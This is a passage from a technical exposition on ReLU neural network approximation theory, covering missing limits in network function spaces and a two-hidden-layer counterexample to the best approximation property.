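Lindsey also proves that, in the distance for the whole input space, every missing limit of a ReLU architecture with one output involves a similar cancellation. We can rescale the units to keep all hidden-layer weights and biases bounded, so that only the output weights grow. For the limit to exist, the units of the last hidden layer must then approach functions that cancel in some combination. In the example, both second-layer units divided by M tend to g, and L is M times their difference. Such a cancellation does not guarantee that the limit is missing, because the same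 architecture can sometimes compute it with other weights.

In November 2026, Martinet and Bungert published a second counterexample, with hidden widths 4 and 6 and any number of inputs from two up.

### Continuous targets without a best network

The set of functions an architecture can compute may contain a best approximation to every continuous target even if the set is not closed. This is true of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output under the mean-square error on convex regions, although these networks can approach step functions that they cannot compute. If a limit of such networks has a jump, two units can replace the jump with a steep ramp centred on it, and a suitable ramp fits a continuous target better than the jump does.

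Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, shows that this argument breaks down with two hidden layers, of widths 2 and 1. As t grows, the network

ReLU(1 + ReLU(y) − t·ReLU(x))

approaches a function that equals 1 + ReLU(y) for x < 0 and 0 for x > 0. Its ramp lies entirely on the side where x is positive, because the second-layer crease bends. Kassing constructs a continuous target that equals the jump function except in a strip around x = 0, where its values favour steeper ramps. The squared error of this network, added up over the region, exceeds that of the jump function by

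25/(8t) + 19c/(12t²),

where c is a positive constant in the target. Increasing t therefore always helps, and Kassing proves that no other choice of weights in this architecture gives a best approximation.
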